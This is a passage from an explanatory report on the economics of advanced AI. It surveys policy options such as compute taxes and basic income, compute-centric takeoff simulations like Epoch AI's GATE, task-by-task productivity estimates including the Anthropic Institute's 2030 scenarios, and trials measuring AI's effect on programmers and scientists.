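The effect of a compute tax depends on who pays it. A tax on a consumer's chatbot subscription is a consumption tax, while a tax on a hospital's chips makes care more expensive and discourages the hospital from investing in better equipment. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore exempt businesses during the first stage and tax computing equipment mainly in the second. A compute or robot tax could also steer companies toward technology that helps workers instead of replacing them. Korinek notes that steering technology this way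 is useful when redistribution is costly, but becomes less effective as labor loses importance. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* objects that the case for using such a tax to fund a basic income relies on overconfident predictions about decades of technological change.

### Public ownership and basic income

A government can also buy shares in companies and pay the dividends to its citizens. Alaska's Permanent Fund already works this way. Korinek and Lockwood see public ownership as insurance, because the shares would pay the most in a future where AI succeeded and tax revenue from wages collapsed. Imas favors such a fund because it would keep demand up without taxing innovation. He would not let people sell their stakes, since someone who sold too early could end up with neither wages nor dividends.

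The government has to buy the shares first, and if it pays the market price, the public gains only to the extent that AI turns out more profitable than investors expected. A fund limited to public stock markets would also miss the private companies where Trammell and Patel expect some of the highest returns. A state that owned a large part of the economy would have a lot of power over companies, which could be dangerous if citizens lost control of the state.

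A basic income needs one of these sources of revenue. Paying everyone a quarter of today's average income would cost 25 percent of today's output, but only 12.5 percent if output doubled. The payments would reach people whether or not they could find work. Weinzierl doubts that a basic income would be enough to help societies adjust to mass displacement. He would rather subsidize work, including work that gives people meaning but pays little today. Subsidized work keeps people active, but it takes up time they might prefer to spend in other ways.

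### What GDP misses and what stays scarce

GDP misses much of the benefit of cheap and free goods because it values them at their market prices. Imas recounts that the price of lighting a home fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s. People bought far more light, but not 40,000 times as much, so spending on lighting shrank to a tiny share of the economy even though homes were much better lit.

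AI could have the same effect on services. If a patient stops paying a doctor $200 for advice and gets equally good advice free from an AI system, GDP falls by $200 until the patient spends the money on something else, even though the patient is $200 better off. GDP can also overstate how well people are doing, because it can keep growing while people who have lost their wages become much poorer.

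Some things stay scarce even when machine-made goods are cheap. Korinek expects the "human touch" to become a bottleneck as the price of those goods falls. The supply of land in the most popular places is fixed, and Trammell and Patel suggest the very rich might bid up the price of the most beautiful beaches.

Suppose wages stay the same, rents double and everything else becomes 90 percent cheaper. A household that spent 30 percent of its income on rent could buy everything it used to buy for 67 percent of the old cost, while one that spent 60 percent on rent would need 24 percent more money than before. Rents need not rise like this, because robots could make building much cheaper and people who no longer commute could live where land is cheap.

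## Simulations that start from computing power

The models so far mostly take the speed of automation as given. Korinek and Suh, for example, assume full automation arrives in 5 or 20 years. Compute-centric simulations estimate that speed from spending on chips, the price of computation and the efficiency of software.

These simulations assume that a certain amount of *training compute* would be enough to produce AGI. Training compute is the total number of operations used to create an AI model, not counting those needed to run it afterwards. Nobody knows how much AGI would require. The usual estimates come from a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who reasoned from the computation done by the human brain and by evolution. *GATE* uses a default of 10^36.5 operations, or about 3 × 10^36, and allows values from 10^33 to 10^41. The default is about 60 billion times larger than its figure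 for the largest training run as of the start of 2025, which was about 5 × 10^25 operations for Google's Gemini Ultra.

Reaching it wouldn't take 60 billion times as many chips, because three kinds of progress multiply:

effective training compute = software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent on the training run

The simulation then converts effective training compute into the share of tasks that AI can do.

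### Davidson's model

The simulations grew out of a model that Tom Davidson presented in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, it combines Cotra's approach with the task-based growth theory of Aghion, Jones and Jones. Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that organizations could profitably make the switch within a year if they prioritized it, so the model measures what AI could do rather than what companies have adopted.

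His best guess is that the second kind of AI needs 10,000 times as much effective training compute as the first, though he finds anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. He then estimates the time in stages.

| What the estimate includes | Years from 20 to 100 percent |
|---|---|
| Effective training compute grows about threefold a year | 8 |
| More realistic limits on human investment | 12 |
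| AI also helps with research and production | 5 |
| Uncertain inputs, drawn at random (median) | 4 |
| AI research may be easier to automate than other work (median) | 3 |

Help from AI cuts the transition from 12 years to 5, the largest change in the table. The final range is wide, with a tenth of the simulations taking less than 0.8 years and a tenth taking more than 12.5. The median date for AGI is 2043, ten years earlier than in Cotra's framework with the same training requirements. The model leaves out shortages of training data and delays in putting AI to use.

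### The three parts of GATE

GATE, which Epoch AI released in March 2025, adds a fuller account of investment. Its first part, AI development, converts spending on chips, chip research and software research into effective compute. Better software improves every chip in use, while better chip designs improve only new purchases. Returns to research spending diminish sharply, so a hundredfold increase in the software research budget makes progress only 1.9 times as fast.

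Building chips quickly is also expensive, because factories and their suppliers take years to expand. With the default settings, the cost of expansion is

spending = V/8 × [(1 + 2x)^4 − 1]

where V is what the existing chips would cost at normal prices and x is the number of new chips divided by the number of existing ones. For a small expansion this is close to V × x, the normal price. Buying as many chips as already exist costs ten times the normal price. Chips also wear out at 30 percent a year.

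The automation part divides effective compute between training better models and running existing ones. AI automates nothing new until training compute passes a threshold. After that, each tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of percentage points to the share of tasks AI can do, until it can do them all. A model can also do harder tasks if it runs for longer. Running it for up to 100,000 times as long can substitute for up to 316 times as much training compute.

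In the production part, the rest of the compute runs "digital workers", which replace people perfectly in any task AI can do. Digital and human work combine with ordinary capital to produce output. An imaginary planner then divides output between consumption and investment to maximize people's well-being over time. Investment pays for more chips and research, which lead to more automation, more output and more investment.

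Epoch AI lists the first four inputs in the table as the ones that matter most. The fifth determines how severe bottlenecks are.

| Input | Default | Range considered |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute for AGI | 10^36.5 | 10^33 to 10^41 |
| Part of the distance to AGI over which automation happens | 55% | 40–80% |
| β for chip research | 0.19 | 0.14–0.23 |
| β for software research | 0.8 | 0.3–2 |
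| σ between tasks | 0.6 | 0.17–0.83 |

The second row measures distance in factors of ten. AGI is 10.8 factors of ten above the largest run of early 2025, so new automation begins 5.9 factors of ten before AGI, and each one adds 15 percentage points. The default σ comes from measurements of the whole economy. It should probably be lower if, as Jones and Tonetti argue, tasks replace one another less easily than capital replaces labor.

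### One round of the loop

The default inputs are enough to work through one round by hand. The simulation starts in 2025 with world output of $110 trillion, 3.6 billion workers and enough AI chips for 10^28 operations a year. Suppose the planner spends $11 trillion on chips and $500 billion on software research in the first year, then uses half of the resulting compute for training in the second year. These amounts are illustrative, since the planner chooses its own in the simulation.

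| | At the start | After the round |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per year | 10^28 | 5 × 10^28 |
| Software efficiency | 1 | 2.3 |
| Effective compute per year | 10^28 | 1.2 × 10^29 |
| Largest training run | 5 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^28 |
| Tasks AI can do | 10% | 21% |

Spending $200 billion on chips, roughly what companies spent in 2024, would have doubled the stock. Spending 55 times as much multiplies it by five.

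The training run grows by a factor of about 1,200, far more than the chip stock, because the planner moves half of the world's AI compute into a single run. This largely explains why the simulation takes off so early. At the start, the largest run is about 70,000 times too small to automate anything new. Running models for longer makes up a factor of 316, and devoting all existing AI chips to one run for a year makes up a factor of 200. Together they nearly close the gap without any new chips.

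When AI first becomes able to do a task, it still needs a lot of compute to do it. For a task at the 20 percent mark, the other half of the compute could run about 12 million digital workers, while about 40 million people work on each percentage point of the remaining tasks. But if the next training run is ten times larger, the model doesn't have to run as long, and each digital worker needs only a hundredth of the compute. The same compute could then run 1.2 billion of them.

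Once digital workers are plentiful in a share f of tasks and people have moved to the others, output relative to the start is

(0.9 / (1 − f))^(0.65/(1 − σ))

if ordinary capital stays constant. The 0.9 is the share of tasks that only people could do at first, and 0.65 is the weight of labor in production.

| Tasks automated | Default (σ = 0.6) | σ = 0.3 | Default σ, but nobody changes jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
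| 20% | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 38 | 7.7 | 9 |

Increasing the share of tasks that are automated from 10 to 21 percent raises output by about 23 percent. If that happened within a year, growth would be very fast even though people still did nearly four-fifths of the tasks.

### Results and what has happened since

In GATE, world output grows by 23 percent in 2027 with the default inputs. Potlogea and Ho (2025), who both worked on GATE, call that figure extremely unlikely to be correct. Their paper, *AI and explosive growth redux*, reports that growth can exceed 20 percent once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, while growth above 30 percent requires AI that can do between 50 and 70 percent of them.

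The planner also invests about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24 percent of world output. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI could eventually do all of their work, so automating it sooner is worth a large investment. But the planner knows in advance that every task will be automated, which no real investor does. Even in 2026, actual spending on compute was probably only about 1 percent of world output. To match the result for 2027, world growth would have to rise almost eightfold from its recent historical rate, which *GATE* puts at about 3 percent a year.

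A lack of chips doesn't explain the difference. The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could do about 6 × 10^29 operations a year at full speed. Epoch AI counted only about a tenth of the world's theoretical capacity when it set the starting stock, and counting a tenth here leaves 6 × 10^28, slightly more than the worked example reached by spending $11 trillion. The starting stock was probably too low, because at the simulation's own prices it would cost only $10 billion, a twentieth of what companies were already spending each year.

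Real companies also divided the world's AI compute among competing models, experiments and customers, while the simulation puts half of it into one training run. The simulation therefore overstates how fast the largest run could grow, even if its link between compute and automation is right. That link may also be wrong, and we can't tell from the real economy's slower growth how much each assumption contributes to the error.

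### What slows the simulation down

Epoch AI built three add-ons to test whether obstacles would prevent the acceleration. In the first, companies capture only part of the benefits of research, which makes it less rewarding. In the second, investors are uncertain how much AI will be able to do. In the third, workers whose tasks are automated can never move to other tasks.

Potlogea and Ho found that the research add-on barely changed initial investment. Adding a 50 percent chance that automation would stop at 30 percent of tasks lowered investment from 24 to about 15 percent of world output. With all three add-ons, growth was 12 percent when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, similar to the fastest annual growth of the East Asian economies in the twentieth century. Growth still became explosive around full automation.

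These tests are weaker than they look. In the uncertainty test, investors fear that automation will stop, but it never does, so the result shows how doubt delays investment but not what would happen if automation did stop. Users can instead set a permanent limit on automation, and Epoch AI says the dynamics before the limit remain similar if it is high enough. But with the default σ and ordinary capital held constant, automating 80 percent of tasks and then stopping would raise output about 12-fold in total before the remaining human tasks held it back.

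Changing the main inputs matters more. The following effects come from the model's equations, one change at a time:

- Raising the training requirement from 10^36.5 to 10^41 adds 4.5 factors of ten. At Davidson's average pace of half a factor a year without help from AI, that takes nine more years.
- Lowering σ from 0.6 to 0.3 reduces the gain from automating half of all tasks from 164 to 73 percent.
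- Making chip production harder to expand, by raising the exponent in the cost formula from 4 to 5, reduces the growth of the chip stock in the worked example from fivefold to 3.4-fold.

The simulation has no separate delay for robots, so a digital worker can do physical work as soon as enough compute is available, although a real one would need a machine to control. The simulation also leaves out laws, retraining and the time companies need to reorganize. These omissions all make change happen faster in the simulation.

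### What the reviewers said

In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub praised GATE for its detailed treatment of technology and for taking human bottlenecks seriously. His only real disagreement is with the idea that labor accumulates. He thinks software, ideas and specialized equipment accumulate instead, and that these run digital workers only when needed. He considers the fixed σ a significant limitation. An AI system that helps experienced staff today might supervise or replace them later, so the relationship between people and machines could change completely during the years simulated. New kinds of work could also appear, but GATE has a fixed list of tasks.

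He also questioned the assumption that larger training runs make tasks cheaper to run. The largest models usually cost the most per token, so they save money only if they use far fewer tokens. The assumption matters a great deal in the worked example, where a tenfold larger run cuts the cost of a digital worker by a factor of 100.

Golub would like the model to include taxes and subsidies, which have no role when a planner makes the decisions. A model with a planner also produces no wages or interest rates, so its results can't be checked against market prices. Companies don't pay for the risks they create, so he doubts that they necessarily invest too little in AI research.

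Seth Benzell, a co-author of *Robots Are Us*, and the economist Andrey Fradkin discussed GATE in their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025). Before turning to the details, they put the chance of such fast growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Benzell pointed out that average productivity would have to jump everywhere, including among people who mine ore by hand or clean houses. They found the link between compute and automation largely arbitrary and objected to using a single σ for every pair of tasks, since nobody knows how easily one task, such as trimming hedges, can replace another, such as driving a bus.

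Fradkin added that automating a task may do little for productivity. For example, software now writes the podcast's transcripts, but without it the show would probably have none.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks the transition GATE projects is too slow. Even its 95th-percentile scenario was much slower than the transition he considers most likely. GATE models AI as a growing number of ordinary workers, and he argues that this in effect ignores systems that are faster or better than people. AI also has no direct role in research in the simulation, and speeds it up only by making the economy richer, which leaves more money for research. In Davidson's model, AI's direct role in research was the main source of acceleration. Davidson expected AI to go from human level to far beyond it in less than a year, mainly because AI would take over software research.

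Potlogea and Ho treat criticism from both directions as a reason for moderate confidence. But the omissions don't have to cancel out, since accounting for robots might delay growth by decades or by a few years, and accounting for AI researchers might matter even more or hardly at all.

### Inputs rather than dates

Epoch AI describes GATE's results as forecasts conditional on all of the model's assumptions, not as its own view of the future. It trusts the qualitative patterns much more than the numbers. The simulation can show, for example, that very fast growth doesn't require full automation if σ is near 0.6, or that investors who expect AGI should spend heavily long before that spending earns them anything.

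It can't predict when either will happen. The range for the training requirement alone spans eight orders of magnitude, which would take 16 years to cross at Davidson's average pace. Changing the assumed cost of expanding chip factories would move the date much less.

Observing what AI can already do would narrow the range. With the default inputs, a model trained with less than about 10^28 effective operations can't automate any task that machines couldn't do in 2025, however long it runs. If models trained with less are already automating such tasks, AGI needs less compute than Epoch AI assumed, or automation starts earlier and proceeds more gradually.

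## Estimates that add up savings task by task

Most estimates of AI's effect over the next five or ten years start from the share of today's work that AI will do and how much cheaper it will make that work, rather than from computing power. Economists estimate these two numbers and multiply them.

### Hulten's theorem

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten showed why this multiplication works for a whole economy:

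productivity gain ≈ sum over all tasks of (share of costs × saving on that task)

If a task accounts for 5 percent of all costs and AI makes it 20 percent cheaper, the same output takes 1 percent fewer resources, so the economy can produce about 1 percent more. For small savings, the gain depends only on these two numbers, not on how easily one task can replace another (σ). Firms in a competitive economy already use workers and machines where they add the most, so moving a few of them after a small change adds almost nothing.

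For large savings, σ does matter. The table is for a task that makes up 20 percent of costs, in an economy where workers and machines can move freely between tasks.

| Fall in the task's cost | Gain by the shortcut | Exact gain, σ = 0.5 | Exact gain, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 10% | 13% | 20% |
| 90% | 18% | 34% | 180% |

The shortcut therefore suits a tool that makes people somewhat faster, but not AGI, which could cut the cost of many tasks by 90 percent or more. It also covers only existing work, so it misses new products and scientific discoveries.

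### Two estimates from 2024

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) applied the theorem to AI with inputs from existing studies. A draft had circulated since April 2024, and two months later *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) put different numbers into the same formula. The table starts each calculation with $1,000 of GDP, and each row keeps only the stated share of the amount in the row above.

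| What counts | Acemoglu | Amount | Aghion and Bunel | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | $199 | 60% | $600 |
| Exposed tasks where AI pays for itself within ten years | 23% | $46 | 50% | $300 |
| Labor's part of the cost | 53.5% | $24 | 57% | $171 |
| Saving on that labor | 27% | $6.60 | 40% | $68 |

Acemoglu's $6.60 is a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel get 6.8 percent, or 0.68 points a year. (The abstract of the April draft, which Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quotes, had 0.71 percent. That fits the labor share of 57 percent that Aghion and Bunel took over from Acemoglu.)

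Exposure accounts for the largest part of the gap. Acemoglu's exposure figure comes from a 2023 study of which tasks language models could make much faster. Aghion and Bunel chose a study based on the abilities jobs require, which gives a much higher number. That number is a share of tasks, not of GDP, and Aghion and Bunel assume the two are similar.

For profitability, both estimates start from research on computer vision, which found that AI would pay for itself in 23 percent of the relevant tasks at the costs of the time. Acemoglu keeps that percentage for the whole decade. Aghion and Bunel assume computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, which raises the share to about 50 percent.

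The savings figures come from early experiments. Acemoglu averages a 40 percent gain for analysts and a 14 percent gain for customer service staff. Aghion and Bunel add a 56 percent gain for programmers, which Acemoglu left out because the experiment tested a very narrow task. Their average comes to 40 percent only if it uses the 25 percent gain that customer service staff reached after a few months instead of the initial 14 percent.

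MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the inputs. Aghion and Bunel's are higher by factors of 3.0 for exposure, 2.2 for profitability, 1.5 for savings and 1.07 for the labor share. None of these differences looks extreme alone, but multiplied together they make the result ten times as large.

Aghion and Bunel estimate a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year. They call 0.68 the median, though it is the product of their preferred inputs. Filippucci, Gal and Schief, economists at the OECD, also started from Acemoglu's method and estimated 0.3 to 0.9 points.

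Aghion and Bunel also estimate AI's effect by comparing it with earlier technologies. Annual productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points when electricity spread through European industry in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points during the American computer boom that began in the mid-1990s. If AI matched either one, productivity growth would rise by the same amount, and the increase would last about a decade. This comparison assumes that electricity and computers caused the whole acceleration, and it relies on two technologies that are famous because they succeeded.

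### Which inputs are out of date

The profitability input is the most clearly outdated by advances in AI. Acemoglu's 23 percent reflects computer vision before the current generation of AI, and Aghion and Bunel's 22 percent yearly fall in costs covers only hardware. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* that the price businesses pay per million tokens fell from about $1.15 to $0.68 between March and the late summer of 2026. Part of that 41 percent drop came from customers choosing cheaper models, but it is still far faster than either estimate allowed for.

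The savings are also out of date, because they come from experiments in which AI gave people suggestions, before it could finish long tasks by itself. Korinek and colleagues cite an analysis of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude that implies a fivefold gain in productivity on the tasks involved. They themselves use much smaller gains of 35 to 57 percent in mid-2026, based on field trials and the most advanced firms.

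Acemoglu's exposure figure now looks low for a forecast that runs to 2034. By late 2025, people were already making substantial use of Claude for tasks that make up 14 percent of American work, even though that measure gives only half weight to use as an assistant.

Correcting one input isn't enough to turn a small estimate into a large one. If 80 percent of exposed tasks were profitable to automate, instead of 23 percent, Acemoglu's formula would give 0.23 percentage points a year, still a third of Aghion and Bunel's result.

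The slow spread of AI, by contrast, still supports low estimates. Nolan cites an index by the payments company Ramp in which 56.1 percent of businesses were paying for AI, but the share had risen by only 0.4 points in August 2026. Businesses that pay for AI also may not use it for much of their work. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all.

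Korinek and colleagues assume that in mid-2026 people used AI for 10 percent of the work in the tasks it affects, or 1.4 percent of all work. With a gain of 42 percent per task, this use would already have raised productivity by about 0.3 percent. That is nearly half of what Acemoglu expected over ten years, but too little to see in national statistics. The 10 percent figure is a judgment based on business surveys, so the result is only a rough check.

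Neither 2024 estimate includes AI's effect on research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important channels. It argues that even a moderate shift toward research that relies on computation could double productivity growth. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge the same omission, but say their estimate could also be too high because a few large companies control the data and computing power that newcomers need.

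### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

In September 2026 the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI company Anthropic, published a more detailed model by Anton Korinek, Charles Jones, Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory. They worked out what three sets of inputs would mean for the United States in 2030.

| Input for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
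| Share of the work in those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

Hulten's theorem approximates the productivity results well. In the substantial scenario, it gives a gain of about 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or 3.2 percent, where 0.6 is the labor share and 0.45 is the 57 percent gain expressed as a logarithm. The exact solution, with σ at 0.5, is 2.9 percent. The calculation depends only on the saving, so the result is the same whether AI helps a worker or replaces one, although that difference greatly affects who receives the money.

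In the same scenario, GDP rises by 8.3 percent, much more than productivity, because automation also makes capital more profitable. People then invest more, and by 2030 the country has 13.8 percent more capital than it would without AI. With a capital share of 40 percent, the extra capital adds about 5.5 points to the 3 from productivity, and higher unemployment subtracts about half a point. Acemoglu's 0.66 percent is therefore not comparable with these GDP figures.

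The MIT Stone Center converted the scenarios' productivity gains into yearly rates of 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 percentage points, which allows a fairer comparison with other estimates. The modest scenario is somewhat above Acemoglu's estimate, and the substantial one is somewhat below Aghion and Bunel's.

Capital can't grow immediately, so Korinek and colleagues assume that its stock rises by 3 percent for every 1 percent increase in the rent it earns. They split workers into two groups. One group, cognitive workers, makes up 62 percent of the total and includes managers, professionals, salespeople and office staff. AI affects only this group's tasks, and those who lose their jobs have to look for new ones, mostly in the other group's occupations.

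| 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
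| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The 15.4 percent growth in the extreme scenario comes from very fast adoption. According to the model's formulas, the share of all work done with AI rises from 17 to 30 percent in 2029 alone. On the same assumptions, growth would later have to slow because AI never affects more than 62 percent of tasks. The three scenarios hardly differ before 2028, so economic data from 2026 and 2027 may not show which one the country is following, although data on AI use could show it earlier.

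Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years and consider 4 to 5 percent more reasonable, which is close to the substantial scenario. According to Nolan's summary, Moll argues in part that double-digit growth would require automation to spread much faster than it ever has and people to keep buying whatever AI makes cheap. The extreme scenario assumes this faster spread but doesn't model whether people would keep buying.

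Anthropic, which sells AI, published the economic model, and some inputs, such as the share of tasks affected in 2026, come from its own records of how people use Claude. A commercial interest could push the results either way, since forecasts of high growth may attract investors while forecasts of 12 percent unemployment may attract regulation. Anthropic asked outside economists for comments but not for their endorsement. *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some of them saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one already understates what the data show.

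### Why office workers lose and others gain

In the extreme scenario, cognitive workers compete for fewer tasks, which lowers their pay. Electricians and nurses' aides gain because demand for their work rises as the economy gets richer and AI can't do that work, as usually happens when σ is below 1. Many office workers would like to switch to these jobs, but few can do so quickly.

Korinek and colleagues used American employment records to estimate how hard it is to switch between the two groups. In these records, one in seven people who find a job switch groups, which implies that an unemployed person's search is only 17 percent as effective in the other group as in their own. They lowered this to 8 percent in the substantial scenario and 4 percent in the extreme one, reasoning that professionals switch less often than salespeople and that many people would be searching at once. These lower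 figures are assumptions, since AI has not yet displaced enough people to measure them.

The more slowly wages adjust, the more of the damage shows up as unemployment. In the baseline, the gap between actual cognitive pay and the pay at which everyone could find work halves each year. If pay in the extreme scenario adjusted at once, it would be 42 percent lower than without AI, and 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If pay hardly adjusted, it would be 2.8 percent higher than without AI, and 24 percent of them would be unemployed.

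The supply of capital matters even more for the average wage. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is 9.7 percent higher than without AI. It would instead be 9.2 percent lower if capital responded only a third as strongly to higher returns, and 30 percent higher if investors supplied any amount of capital at today's return. Korinek and colleagues chose a fairly strong response because companies can build data centers in a year or two with money from around the world. The shortages of chips, memory and power described in earlier sections would weaken that response.

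Workers as a group earn almost exactly as much in the extreme scenario as without AI, because they receive 45 percent of an economy that is 32 percent larger (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60). Owners of capital receive the entire gain. A transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare, would restore cognitive workers' lost income.

Compensating workers is harder to afford if AI replaces many people but saves little money. Korinek and colleagues combine the substantial scenario's AI with the extreme scenario's job losses and a weak response of capital. GDP is then 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but restoring cognitive workers' income would take 84 percent of the gain.

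### What American adults expect

Korinek and colleagues also ran the model on the public's expectations. In August 2026 the polling company Morning Consult asked 10,980 American adults what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it, how much time it saves, whether it will work alone and how long displaced workers will need to find a new occupation. Korinek and colleagues turned each person's answers into inputs and used the model to calculate GDP and unemployment, which respondents didn't have to predict.

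| Input for 2030 | Median answer | Middle half of answers | Substantial scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects | 44% | 20–59% | 30% |
| Share of the work in those tasks done with AI | 40% | 22–61% | 40% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 55% | 9–177% | 57% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 47% | 25–65% | 75% |

In the median result, GDP is 8.6 percent higher than it would be without AI and unemployment is 4.6 percent, which is close to the substantial scenario. Anthropic's website rounds these figures to 10 and 5 percent. The middle half of the GDP results runs from 3 to 19 percent. Only 3,259 people answered all five questions about 2030, partly because a randomly chosen group got questions about 2027 instead.

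The result depends heavily on how answers to the first question are converted into a share of cognitive work. Respondents chose from eight tasks, ranging from routine emails to a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, and the median respondent expected AI to master six by 2030. The conversion treats this as 71 percent of all cognitive work. But cognitive workers who were asked directly what share of their own hours AI could handle by then gave a median answer of 27 percent. Using 27 percent would reduce the productivity gain in the shortcut formula from about 4.6 to 1.8 percent.

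### Why faster research adds so little

In all three scenarios, AI's effect on research raises output per worker by less than 1 percent by 2030. The small effect is surprising because Korinek also co-wrote the network model in which automated research can make growth explode, and Jones co-wrote an earlier model with the same possibility.

In the Anthropic Institute's model, the share of GDP spent on research rises from 3.5 percent in 2024 to 4.1 percent in 2030, with or without AI. If AI makes GDP 32 percent higher, research spending is therefore also 32 percent higher, which raises the yearly growth of ideas from 1.67 percent to only 2.02 percent. If research spending stayed 32 percent higher forever, technology would end up only about 10 percent more advanced than without AI, because ideas get harder to find. By 2030 it is 0.6 percent more advanced, since most of the increase in spending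 comes late in the period.

The effect is small mostly because the model treats research like any other part of the economy, with a lot of physical work that AI can't do. That description fits laboratory experiments better than software research. The short horizon matters less, since the same equations would put technology about 23 percent ahead by 2030 if AI multiplied research effort by ten at the start of 2028.

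The model also leaves out the feedback that drives an explosion in the network model. In it, research makes people more productive but never improves AI, whose progress is set by the scenario's inputs. Self-improving AI can appear only as a faster rise in those inputs, so the model can't provide evidence for or against an explosion. Korinek and colleagues say their estimate of the research effect is probably too low.

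### Omissions and their direction

The model stops at 2030 because it doesn't include robots that can take over physical jobs. Such robots would probably raise output further, but they would also compete with the workers whose wages rise by 34 percent in the extreme scenario, and with the office workers trying to move into the same jobs.

The model also leaves out the drop in demand that job losses could cause, because in it the economy always sells everything it can produce. Building data centers raises demand, and some reviewers asked Anthropic to say more clearly that the model omits this too. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) lists recessions, financial turmoil and political resistance to data centers as further omissions.

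None of the scenarios includes new government policy, although governments could retrain workers or share the gains in the ways described earlier, and could also slow AI down. In the model, an accountant who becomes an electrician immediately earns as much as other electricians, so some losses come out too small. The model also leaves out improvements in machines at tasks they already did before 2024. This makes the results too pessimistic for workers, because such improvements would raise growth and, with σ below 1, increase labor's share of income.

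## Experiments and laboratory records on AI in research

The feedback loops between AI and research depend on how much AI speeds up researchers' work. Trials can measure this by comparing similar work with and without AI, but they are small and soon out of date. AI companies' records cover far more work and are more recent, but they have no comparison group.

### Trials with programmers and scientists

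*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (METR, 2025) describes a trial with 16 programmers. They listed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (95 percent interval 2 to 39 percent). The programmers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent.

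These programmers knew their code very well and rejected more than half of what the AI wrote, after spending time reading it. The slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025 and is a poor guide to current ones. The programmers' mistaken beliefs remain more relevant, because many estimates of AI's effect on research come from asking researchers. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged a survey of Anthropic's staff to be weak evidence, partly because METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

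METR (2026) then repeated the experiment with newer tools and 57 programmers. Those who had taken part before needed 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits needed 4 percent less, but both confidence intervals include zero. Between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others didn't join at all. The missing tasks are probably the ones where AI saves the most time, so the true gain was probably larger. This kind of trial will get harder to run as AI becomes more useful and fewer people agree to work without it.

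Transcripts of people working with AI are a possible substitute. METR's *Notes*, a list of informal research updates, describes how Amy Deng used 5,305 transcripts from METR's technical staff to find an upper limit on the time saved. The true saving may be lower because people hand over the tasks that suit an agent, including some they would not have done by hand. Work that passes automatic tests may also not be useful. METR found in March 2026 that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark.

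There are fewer trials in science. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 beginners to do laboratory tasks using either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Of those with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Across all the tasks, AI increased success by an estimated 1.4 times, but the range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect. Beginners struggle with handling cells and liquids, which trained biologists do routinely, so the result can't be applied directly to professional research.

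In May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), a paper by its doctoral student Aidan Toner-Rodgers, and asked for the paper's withdrawal. The paper claimed that a large company had given an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists in random order, and that they discovered 44 percent more materials and filed 39 percent more patents. Prominent economists had praised the paper, and for a while it was the most impressive evidence on AI in research.

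The paper described almost exactly the experiment that economists wanted, which may be why so many people believed it. Its random assignment, large sample and precise figures were useless without reliable data, and readers outside the supposed company had no way to check the data. Its numbers are too unreliable to use, even as a rough guide.

### From a faster task to a faster project

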